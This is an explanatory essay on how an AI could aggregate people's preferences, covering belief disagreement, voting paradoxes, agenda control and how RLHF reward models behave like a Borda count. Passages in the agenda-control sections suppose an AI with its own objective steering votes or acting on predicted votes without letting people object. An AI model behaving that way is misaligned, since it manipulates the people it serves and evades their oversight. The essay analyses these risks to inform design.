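Malter and Metcalfe report less favourable judgments in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*. They asked people to judge the morality of two "rational" scenarios based on Nash's work. Over 80% considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. These judgments may not count against the Nash product, because the abstract discusses Nash's bargaining solution together with Nash equilibria, which are a different concept and can be bad for everyone involved. But the judgments suggest that people can accept an outcome as a good compromise between groups and still think it wrong.

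## What if people disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone, including the AI, assigns the same probabilities to the same events. When people disagree about the probabilities, even an AI that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can choose something that everybody considers worse than another available option.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between two people, here called Ivy and Jonas. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Before anyone has seen the cake, Ivy is 90% sure that it is red and Jonas is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it, with Ivy getting the whole cake if it is red and Jonas getting it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and only 20 from an equal split, so both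 want the bet.

A robot that gives them equal weight will split the cake anyway, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. The robot can see the colour when it decides, but the colour doesn't affect what the cake is worth to anyone. If one person's weight were more than twice the other's, the robot would give that person the whole cake, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can give both people the 27 they each expect from the bet.

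### Agreement for opposite reasons

The robot may still be right to refuse. Whatever the colour, the bet would give Ivy and Jonas a total of 30, while the split would give them 40. They prefer the bet only because each expects the other to lose.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each, losing is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Each is 90% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 and wants to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4. An AI that weights them equally would therefore override their unanimous preference and stop the duel, whatever it believed about their skill, which would save the life of the man who would have lost.

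People who differ in both their beliefs and their values can support the same option because the two differences cancel out. The economist Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity". *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a two-thirds majority rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it. People could likewise consent to an AI's decision rule because each side expects the AI to decide in its favour.

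Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a unanimous preference should count only if everyone could still hold it while sharing the same beliefs. A trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes cannot be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The duel fails this test because each man would need more than a five-in-six chance of winning. The bet on the cake also fails because each person would need more than a two-in-three chance. If losing the duel lowered a man's utility by only 0.5, an even chance of winning would be worth 0.25 to each man, and their agreement would pass.

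### Why unanimity leads to dictatorship

An AI could try to maximise expected utility while respecting every unanimous preference, including spurious ones. Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts how Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in 1995 showed that this leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ.

Suppose Ivy is 90% sure that a cake is red, and Jonas is only 10% sure. A ticket that pays Ivy 10 units of utility if the cake is red is worth as much to her as 9 units for certain. If nobody else cares what Ivy gets, everyone is indifferent between the ticket and the 9 units, so the AI must be too. If Ivy has any weight, the AI must therefore give red a probability of 90%. A similar ticket for Jonas is worth 1 unit to him, so if he has any weight, the AI must give red a probability of 10%. It cannot do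 both, so at least one of them must have zero weight. In a larger group, only people with exactly the AI's beliefs can have any weight, so if no two people have the same beliefs, only one of them can.

The problem is less severe if people's beliefs are vague. Suppose Ivy considers any probability of red between 50% and 90% plausible, and Jonas any probability between 10% and 60%. An AI that reserves judgment when plausible probabilities conflict can use the range they share, 50% to 60%, and give both of them weight. But Nakamura shows that when people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the AI can give everyone weight only if some probability is most plausible to everyone. If Ivy's most plausible figure is 51% and Jonas's is 50%, the AI has to ignore one of them.

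This overstates the danger of small disagreements. If Ivy and Jonas were each only 51% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 15.3 to each of them, and they would both rather split the cake. An AI with fixed weights and a probability between theirs would still violate unanimity in some choices. But the most that everyone could lose, by their own estimates, shrinks as their beliefs get closer. A designer who accepts small violations doesn't have to appoint a dictator.

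### Giving more weight to better predictors

Critch and Russell keep unanimity but give up fixed weights. They look for a plan that is efficient when each person judges it by their own beliefs. When lotteries are allowed, any such plan maximises some weighted sum of Ivy's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, and Jonas's, calculated with his.

Each of these expectations is an average over the things the AI might observe, so the AI can find the best action for each observation separately. After observing *o*, it maximises

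*w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o)* + *w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o)*.

Here *w₁* is Ivy's starting weight, *P₁(o)* is the probability she assigned to the observation *o*, and *E₁(U₁ | o)* is the utility she would expect after observing *o*. The second term contains the same quantities for Jonas. In effect, the AI multiplies each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what it has observed.

If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Ivy's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Jonas's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Ivy the whole cake now scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so the AI carries out the bet. If Ivy and Jonas had the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and the result would be Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

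This formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but it changes how much a person's interests count rather than how far their beliefs are trusted. The new weights also apply to everything the AI does afterwards. Because Jonas was wrong about a cake, his illness will count for a ninth as much as Ivy's if the AI later distributes medicine.

Small differences in accuracy can lead to huge differences in weight. Suppose the AI makes a series of yes-or-no observations, and Ivy puts the chance of "yes" at 60% each time while Jonas puts it at 50%. If 60% of the answers are "yes", Ivy's weight is about 7.5 times Jonas's after 100 observations and more than 500 million times his after 1,000. The AI would then sacrifice almost anything that mattered to Jonas for a trivial benefit to Ivy. Jonas accepted the plan because he thought this outcome very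 unlikely, so there is no unanimous preference against it, but it is still a neglected loss of the worst kind. People who have little education or have been deceived would be especially likely to suffer such a loss.

Critch and Russell assume that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. They also note that such an agreement works only if people are willing to uphold it once the bets are settled. Jonas would have little reason to uphold it, and if he still had some control over the AI, he might try to stop it.

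There is still a serious argument for accepting the bets. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a longer version of the same work, considers two nations that could either share a powerful AI or each build their own. If they build separately, they may race and neglect safety. Letting each nation bet on its own beliefs makes a shared AI more attractive to both, so even a spurious agreement may be worth honouring if they would otherwise race.

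It would be better still to reduce the disagreement before committing to a plan. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that settling people's bets is wasteful for society when the AI knows more than they do. If the robot already knew the cake was red, it could tell Jonas, and he would no longer want to bet.

### Combining beliefs

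Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead weaken the unanimity requirement. The AI has to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that the choice depends on. They prove that the AI's utility function is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. In the duel, weighting the two men's probabilities equally gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and the AI expects a total utility of −4 if they fight.

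But people can give an event the same probability for different reasons. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a case with racehorses. Suppose three horses are running, Ivy knows only that the first cannot win, and Jonas knows only that the second cannot. Each thinks the third has a 50% chance, so both are indifferent between betting on it and against it. The restricted condition requires the AI to be indifferent too, although Ivy's and Jonas's knowledge together implies that the third horse will win. Pivato and Tchouante, in *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), add that an AI that knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their knowledge.

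Averaging also causes trouble when new information arrives. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) illustrates this with a variant of the duel. The first man gets a utility of 1 from winning and −5 from losing, while the second gets 1 from winning and 0 from losing, because he doesn't mind dying. With equal weights, the average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The second man wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

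| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

With the averaged probabilities, the duel has an expected value of −0.75, so the AI forbids it. Then everyone learns that the weapons are equally good. If the AI updates its averaged probabilities, the first man's chance of winning becomes 83% and the duel's expected value becomes about 0.08, so the AI allows it. If the two men update first and the AI averages their new probabilities, his chance is 72% and the expected value is −0.19, so the AI forbids it. An AI that averages people's current beliefs at each step will therefore abandon earlier plans even when nothing unexpected has happened, and other people can exploit this.

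Dietrich solves this by combining values with a weighted sum but beliefs with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the AI multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Learning that the weapons are equal doesn't change the ratio between the two possibilities that remain. That ratio is 17 to 1 for the first man and 1 to 1 for the second, so the AI's ratio is √17, or about 4.1 to 1, and the first man's chance is about 80%, whether the AI combines their beliefs before or after the news. Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possibilities and people's values stay fixed, only rules of this form let a group maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, change its preferences continuously with its members' preferences, and respect a minimal kind of unanimity.

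This minimal unanimity applies only when people have the same beliefs about everything. If they disagree about anything, the AI may go against all of them, even on a choice that depends only on events whose probabilities they agree on. The rule therefore handles the racehorses correctly. Ivy gives the first horse a probability of zero and Jonas gives the second zero, so the product of their probabilities is zero for both horses, and the third is certain to win.

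The same arithmetic could be dangerous if someone is wrongly certain. Under the geometric rule, one person who gives a disaster a probability of zero makes the AI treat it as impossible, as long as that person has any weight at all. A probability just above zero also has a strong effect when the AI combines only a few people's views. If Ivy puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and Jonas puts it at one in a billion, the AI's probability is about one in 95,000, while a plain average would be 5%. A designer would need to limit how extreme anyone's probabilities may be.

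### Reserving judgment

Researchers have recently looked for weaker conditions that suit people who are unsure. Kurata and Nakamura's condition for uncertain tastes is that the AI must not consider A at least as good as B if nobody does. This condition works less well for uncertain beliefs. Their paper *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that it can enforce spurious agreement even among people who consider the same probabilities plausible.

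Suppose a reform gives Ivy 30 and Jonas −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives both of them 0, and both think each state's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80% for the state she prefers, Ivy expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she does not consider the status quo at least as good. Jonas reasons the same way about the other state. Under the condition, the AI therefore may not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform brings a total of −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that an AI that meets the condition can give weight to several people only if they all have the same precise probabilities. Otherwise it has to adopt one person's values.

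They avoid this by applying the condition only where people's tastes do not conflict. Suppose the reform now gives both Ivy and Jonas 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ivy thinks its probability is between 60% and 80%, and Jonas thinks it is between 20% and 30%. Neither is confident that the reform is worthwhile, but an AI that adopted only Ivy's highest figure would go ahead. Under the new condition, the AI must also consider at least one probability between Jonas's 30% and Ivy's 60%, so it cannot endorse the reform. In general, the AI must include some average for every combination of people's plausible probabilities, so it cannot discard inconvenient estimates.

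In their 2026 paper on uncertain tastes, Kurata and Nakamura also consider a much weaker rule. If everyone prefers A to B, the AI may reserve judgment, but it must not consider B at least as good as A. Only one of the AI's possible utility functions then needs to be a weighted sum of people's utilities. The rule would suit an AI that can wait or ask when undecided, though waiting can also do harm if doing nothing leads to B.

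### Different degrees of patience

Fixed weights cause a similar problem when people agree about the facts but care differently about the future. Pitis's main example is a procrastinator choosing between play and work, and the same problem arises for a household robot with two owners. Suppose the robot can spend each day cooking for Kira or repairing the house for Leo. A day of cooking is worth 0.5 to Kira, who values each day half as much as the day before. A day of repairs is worth 0.3 to Leo, who values each day 90% as much as the day before.

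| Plan | Kira's value | Leo's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cook | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always repair | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cook for one day, then repair | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Cook for two days, then repair | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot's best plan is to cook today and start repairs tomorrow. But if it adds up the values again each day, it gets the same table and decides to cook for one more day. It then never repairs anything, which is the worst plan in the table.

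Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose an AI obeys the VNM axioms, is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and still prefers tomorrow what it plans today. If people discount the future at different rates, its rewards must depend on what has happened before as well as on the current situation and action.

The solution is to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor after every step. After the first day, Kira's weight is 0.5 and Leo's is 0.9. Another day of cooking before the repairs now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting the repairs scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the robot keeps to its plan. Like Jonas after his bad prediction, Kira loses influence under a plan that was efficient at the start. After ten days, Leo's weight is more than 350 times hers.

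Pitis objects to letting the first day's preferences govern forever, because people change and later generations would have no say. Under an alternative called "historical discounting", the inherited weights gradually fade and new ones replace them. Pitis tested this on a version of the procrastinator's problem in which the taste for play changed over time. With one setting, the agent adapted to the new taste and still scored 3.16 out of a possible 3.20 by the first day's preferences. Designers could try the same approach with people who predicted badly, gradually restoring some of their weight. The bets would then be less attractive at the start, but nobody could permanently lose all influence.

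### What remains of the case for a weighted sum

Disagreement about facts does not strengthen the case for maximin or a penalty for inequality. The proposals above differ on how to handle beliefs and how weights should change, but they all combine people's values by a weighted sum. The maximin AI that gambled with 1,000 lives went against the unanimous preference of people who agreed about every probability, so nobody can excuse its choice by calling their unanimity spurious.

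Mennen's claim that only a weighted sum avoids choices that are bad for everyone needs a qualification, because "bad for everyone" depends on whose beliefs one uses. If the AI evaluates each person's prospects with its own probabilities, a weighted sum never selects an option that is worse for all of them by those probabilities. But how well this protects people depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are. Suppose everyone thinks a new reactor has a 10% chance of melting down, but the AI puts the chance at one in a million and switches the reactor on. If the people are right, the AI has done them all serious harm while following a utilitarian rule perfectly. Even Dietrich's minimal unanimity would have prevented this, because it requires the AI to follow a preference that people share when they also share their beliefs.

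If the AI is right about the reactor, doing what people want would be a mistake, like giving Yudkowsky's Fred the empty box. Mennen's argument concerns people's extrapolated preferences. People who knew more would probably disagree less about facts, so Harsanyi's assumption is more plausible for them than for the public today. An AI that serves people as they are can at least show them its evidence before it acts. That may change their minds and end the conflict, but if they all still object, the AI has a good reason to doubt its own estimate.

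## What goes wrong when an AI follows votes or rankings?

An AI has to know people's utilities to apply a weighted sum, maximin or the Nash product. Rankings are easier to collect, but they don't show how much anyone would gain or lose.

Suppose 100 people vote on a plan under which 51 of them gain 1 unit of utility each and the other 49 lose 100 each. Majority rule adopts the plan because it counts votes and ignores the size of each person's gain or loss. Total utility changes by 51 − 4,900 = −4,849.

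Repeated majority votes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 plans. Under each plan, 51 people gain 1 unit of welfare and the other 49 lose 100 units each. The winners and losers vary so that everyone wins 51 times and loses 49 times. A majority approves every plan, and each person ends up 4,849 units worse off. They could all agree to vote against the plans, but at each vote 51 people would gain by breaking the agreement. A utilitarian AI that weights everyone equally would reject every plan.

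### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings meets five conditions that each look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes them:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for any rankings that people may have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a ranking, never a cycle.
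- *Weak Pareto*: the result respects the unanimity principle.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's preferences always determine the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.

Despite its name, the last condition is not the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. Majority voting on pairs of options can produce cycles, so it fails social ordering, but it meets every other condition. The Borda rule always produces a ranking but violates the last condition.

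A utilitarian rule also violates the last condition as Arrow stated it. Suppose Ben prefers a pool to a library and Carla prefers the library. If the pool would give Ben 3 more units of utility than the library and Carla 1 less, the sum favours the pool. If it would give Ben 1 more and Carla 3 less, the sum favours the library. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so Arrow's condition requires the same result. The sum does meet a version of the condition for utilities, in which the comparison of A and B depends only on each person's utility from A and from B. It also meets the other four conditions, so Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies once an AI can use utilities that are comparable between people.

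The comparison between people has to come from outside the choice itself. Hall and colleagues show that rescaling each person's numbers by the range between their best and worst available options again makes the ranking of two options depend on a third. In their example, option *x* costs two people 2 and 4, *y* costs them 4 and 2, and *z* costs them 3 each. Dividing each person's costs by their range gives *x* and *y* the same total. If the costs of *z* change to 1 and 8, the totals become 4/3 for *x* and 5/3 for *y*, so *x* now wins even though the costs of *x* and *y* haven't changed.

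### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

The three neighbours who lost their large park illustrate how majority voting fails. These utilities fit the rankings they had:

| Option | Ben | Carla | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large park | 10 | 9 | 8 | 27 |
| Library | 0 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Pool | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Small park | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The AI went from the large park to the library, then to the pool and finally to the small park. At each step, two neighbours gained 1 each and the third lost 10, so the total fell from 27 to 3. All three would now vote to return to the large park, and the AI could then repeat the cycle.

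Each neighbour loses one of the three votes. A sequence of votes can harm everyone only if each person loses at least once, because someone who gains at every step must prefer the end to the start. Requiring a larger majority therefore makes such sequences longer. If each change needs 90% support, at most 10% of people can oppose it, so harming everyone takes at least ten changes. That may be enough protection for a committee that meets once a month, but not for an AI that makes thousands of small changes. Requiring unanimity would prevent these sequences but let any one person block a change that helps everybody else.

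### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that paths like the neighbours' are normal when options differ in more than one respect. In his model, each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Unless the ideal points form an unusually symmetrical pattern, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

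Suppose the neighbours have to set a yearly budget for parks and libraries, in thousands of dollars. Ben would most like 30 for each, Carla would most like 70 for parks and 30 for libraries, and Dev would most like 30 for parks and 70 for libraries. They start at 40 for each, and each later budget in the table beats the one before it by majority vote.

| Parks, libraries | Supporters | Distance from Ben's ideal | From Carla's | From Dev's |
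|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | (start) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 59, 59 | Carla, Dev | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 59, 2 | Ben, Carla | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 |
| 2, 2 | Ben, Dev | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| 97, 97 | Carla, Dev | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

After four votes they spend 97 on each, although nobody wanted more than 70 on either, and all three are much further from their ideals than at the start. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explanation of the theorem, describes how to find each proposal. You draw a line between the current option and the ideal points of the voters you want to win over, though the line can pass through some of those points. You then place the new proposal directly across the line, slightly closer to it than the current option is. In the budget example, each line passes through the ideal points of the two supporters.

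The theorem has exceptions. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that there are no cycles if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's ideal in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal then beats every other option. In two dimensions, a similarly stable option exists if one voter's ideal point lies at the centre and the others pair off on exactly opposite sides of it, which is very unlikely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the theorem to a much wider class of preferences and notes that a series of votes can reach "even Pareto dominated points", which are options that everyone considers worse than some other option.

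To use the theorem, whoever chooses the proposals must know how everyone will vote, and voters must choose the option they prefer in each pair without looking ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller add in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving far from the centre can be difficult. They measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that meets every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. One vote can move the outcome at most twice the yolk's radius further from its centre. The neighbours' yolk has a radius of about 12, which is why four votes moved the outcome so far. If the yolk is small, reaching a distant outcome takes many votes and large swings between proposals, while moving towards the centre is easy. Feld and colleagues therefore expect plausible agendas to end near the centre.

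This is reassuring if the AI tries out proposals without favouring any outcome. It is less reassuring if the AI has an objective of its own, because many of the practical obstacles a human chair faces would not apply to it. An AI that predicts people's votes from a model of their preferences could search for a path of a thousand proposals. If it then acts on its predictions without holding the votes, nobody gets a chance to object to the swings.

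### Would it help if people looked ahead?

People who see where a series of votes is heading might reject the first step. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this foresight may not protect them. One of its examples has the same pattern of preferences as the neighbours'. Suppose an AI's own objective ranks the small park first, then the pool, the library and the large park. In each of three rounds, the AI proposes one plan, and the majority chooses between it and the current plan. The winner of the third round is final.

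In the last round, the AI will propose whichever option it likes best among those that can win. It will propose the library if the current plan is the large park, the pool if the current plan is the library, and the small park if the current plan is the pool. Everyone can work this out in advance. In the first round, the AI proposes the library. If the neighbours accept, the remaining two rounds will end with the small park. If they refuse, the large park stays the current plan and the remaining rounds will end with the pool. Ben and Carla both prefer the small park to the pool, so they vote for the library, even though Ben likes it least of all. For the same reason, they support the pool in the second round and the small park in the third.

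The neighbours understand everything and still end up with an option they all consider worse than the one they had. They would do better to agree to reject every proposal, but Carla and Dev would break that agreement in the last round and accept the library.

Ali and colleagues call a problem "manipulable" if, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. They prove that in such problems the proposer gets their favourite, whichever option the voting starts from, as long as there are enough rounds. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that with a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. Problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable, and a proposer who can offer people money can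 make any problem manipulable.

The proposer's power depends on the procedure. If the AI had to announce all its proposals in advance, the best it could get from neighbours who look ahead would be the pool, which is at least Dev's first choice. Other researchers have found that a proposer also has much less power when voting can go on indefinitely than when there is a fixed deadline. Designers could therefore limit an AI's influence by letting people add proposals or reopen decisions, though reopening brings back the risk of endless cycles.

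### Voting on all the options at once

The AI could instead ask for complete rankings and choose from the whole list in one step. Under the Borda rule, an option gets a point each time somebody ranks it above another option. The large park gets 6 points, the library 5, the pool 4 and the small park 3, so the neighbours keep the large park.

Several common rules never choose an option that everyone ranks below another available one:

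| Rule | Winner | Can an option that everyone ranks below another win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | No |
| Borda | Most points | No |
| Copeland | Most victories in pairwise majority votes | No |
| Random ballot | Favourite of a randomly chosen person | No |
| Veto | Fewest last places | Only by winning a tie |
| Successive majority votes | Survivor of the last vote | Yes |

If everyone prefers the large park to the small park, the small park is nobody's favourite, so it cannot win under plurality or random ballot. The large park gets more Borda points from every person. It also beats the small park and every option that the small park beats, so it has more pairwise victories. Under veto, the two parks tie if nobody ranks either last.

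The guarantee covers only options with certain outcomes. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. Random ballot gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both would prefer the compromise. The AI cannot learn this from rankings alone, because the rankings would be the same if the compromise were worth only 1 to each person.

Whoever writes the list of options also has power over the result. Without the small park, the other three options would tie with 3 points each under the Borda rule. Adding the small park, which everyone considers worse than the large park, makes the large park win. If the AI instead added a slightly worse library, the library would win, and a slightly worse pool would make the pool win. Feld and Grofman study how the set of options on the ballot affects the Borda winner in *Borda count in n dimensional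 issue space*. This weakness is relevant to current AI because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains, a standard method of training language models on human feedback behaves like the Borda rule under ideal conditions.

### Why use votes at all?

Counting votes doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. The calculation that the plan for 100 people loses 4,849 units assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. When the difference in stakes is less obvious than in that plan, an AI's estimates of people's utilities may be little better than guesses, and an AI that counts votes doesn't have to rely on them.

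Votes also limit the effect of extreme claims. Suppose a plan gives 99 people 1 unit of utility each and takes 2 from one person. If that person claims to lose 200, an AI that adds up reported utilities will drop the plan, while under majority rule the claim makes no difference. People can also vote dishonestly, but nobody's ballot counts more than once. However, majority rule would also ignore a real loss of 200.

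### How well do votes work on average?

Armstrong and Mattei (2026) ask in *Optimal Voting* which voting rule produces the best results on average when an AI knows only people's rankings. They assume that each person's utilities come independently from the same probability distribution, and that this distribution favours no option in advance. If someone ranks an option second, the AI's best guess of its utility to that person is the average utility of second choices. Adding up these guesses gives a scoring rule, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking. Earlier researchers had proved that no other rule based on rankings achieves a higher expected sum of utilities.

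If a person's utilities for three options are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their first choice is worth 0.75 on average, their second 0.5 and their third 0.25. These averages are equally spaced, so the best scores for first, second and third place are 2, 1 and 0, as in the Borda rule.

Armstrong and Mattei extend this to other goals, including the Nash product. For large numbers of voters, a scoring rule is still the best possible, but the scores depend on the goal. For the Nash product, each score is the average logarithm of the utility. In the same example, the scores are 3, 2 and 0, so being ranked last hurts an option more. As the goal gets closer to maximin, the best rule approaches veto, if utilities cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. A designer who uses votes to avoid choosing between utilitarian and egalitarian goals still makes much the same choice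 when setting the scores.

Armstrong and Mattei also ran simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, comparing each rule with a random choice and a perfectly informed one. None of the familiar rules came close to the best in every setting. When voters and options were random points in a cube and voters preferred nearby options, Borda's scores did almost as well as the best ones they could find. Rules that pick the winner by chance, with better odds for higher-scoring options, did much worse than rules that always pick the highest-scoring option.

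These results are of little use for judging the risk of a disaster. With only two options, the best scoring rule is majority rule, so it would adopt the plan under which 49 people lose 100 units each. It can still be best on average, because if people's utilities are independent and come from the same distribution, the losers are very unlikely to have a hundred times as much at stake as the winners. In real decisions, one side often has much more at stake, as when a new road saves most people a few minutes and destroys the homes along its route. Armstrong and Mattei themselves describe the assumption of independence as "quite misaligned with reality". Research on distortion, which measures worst-case performance, has shown that without such assumptions there is no limit to how badly the Borda rule can do.

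## Which rules do current AI systems apply, and do they fail in these ways?

Chatbot developers rarely choose a voting rule deliberately, but their usual training method contains one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

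The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses *y* and *z* have rewards *r(y)* and *r(z)*, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers *y* as σ(*r(y)* − *r(z)*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula treats annotators as interchangeable, as if those who disagree were making random errors about a single correct ranking. When they disagree because they want different things, the fit combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose.

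### How fitting a reward becomes a Borda count

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to a sensitive question. Sixty of them like the blunt answer best, then the cautious one, then the evasive one. The other 40 like the cautious answer best, then the evasive one, then the blunt one. If every pair comes up equally often, the results are as follows:

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to evasive | Average | Fitted reward |
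|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The cautious answer gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues give a general theorem that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores if every response can have its own reward and the data show the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the comparison pool.

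The proof looks at one response at a time. If the fitted model predicts that a response wins less often than it really does, raising its reward improves the fit, and if the model predicts too many wins, lowering the reward does. At the best fit, the two averages are therefore equal for every response *y*:

Σ *D(z)*σ(*r(y)* − *r(z)*) = Σ *D(z)P(y* ≻ *z)*.

Here *D(z)* is the share of *z* in the comparison pool, and *P(y* ≻ *z)* is the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. The right side is the Borda score of *y*. The left side increases with *r(y)* and is the same function for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The fitted model has to match only these averages, so it can be wrong about individual pairs. In the example, it predicts that 42% of annotators prefer the blunt answer to the cautious one, but 60% do.

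The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. If evasive answers made up less than a fifth of it, the blunt answer would get the highest reward, even though no one's preferences had changed. The parks and libraries example has the same weakness, but the weakness matters more here because a language model usually generates the pool and may produce dozens of variants of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though its designers must decide which responses count as similar.

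Before fitting the reward, many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. The blunt answer then ranks first, with two victories.

The last stage of training can magnify a small difference in reward. In the simplest version, it multiplies each response's original probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the cautious and blunt answers start equally likely, the cautious one becomes 1.4 times as likely as the blunt one when β is 1, and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

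### How a reward model can go against everyone

The Borda rule never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less, so RLHF would respect unanimity if every response had its own score. But a reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from a limited number of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features.

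In a small example, responses vary in two features, detail and clarity. Two-thirds of the annotators value both equally, and the other third care only about having less detail. Each annotator always picks the response they prefer.

| First response, compared with the second | Number of comparisons | Share who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more unit of detail | 600 | 2/3 |
| 1 more unit of detail and 1 more of clarity | 600 | 2/3 |
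| 1 less unit of detail and 2 more of clarity | 6 | all |

Extra clarity does not raise the share in the second row, because the people who value it already preferred the first response. The fitted weight for clarity is therefore only 0.13, compared with 0.61 for detail. In the third row, every annotator prefers the first response, but its reward is 0.35 lower than that of the second.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use the analogy of a limited budget to explain why a reward model can fail to learn a unanimous preference. When annotators disagree about a kind of comparison, any large difference in reward fits one side badly, so disagreement keeps the parameters small. The limited parameter size goes where it reduces errors most, to common comparisons and those between very different responses. A unanimous preference of a rare kind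 may get almost none of it. A strict cap on parameter size can have the same effect even with one annotator, whose preferences don't conflict.

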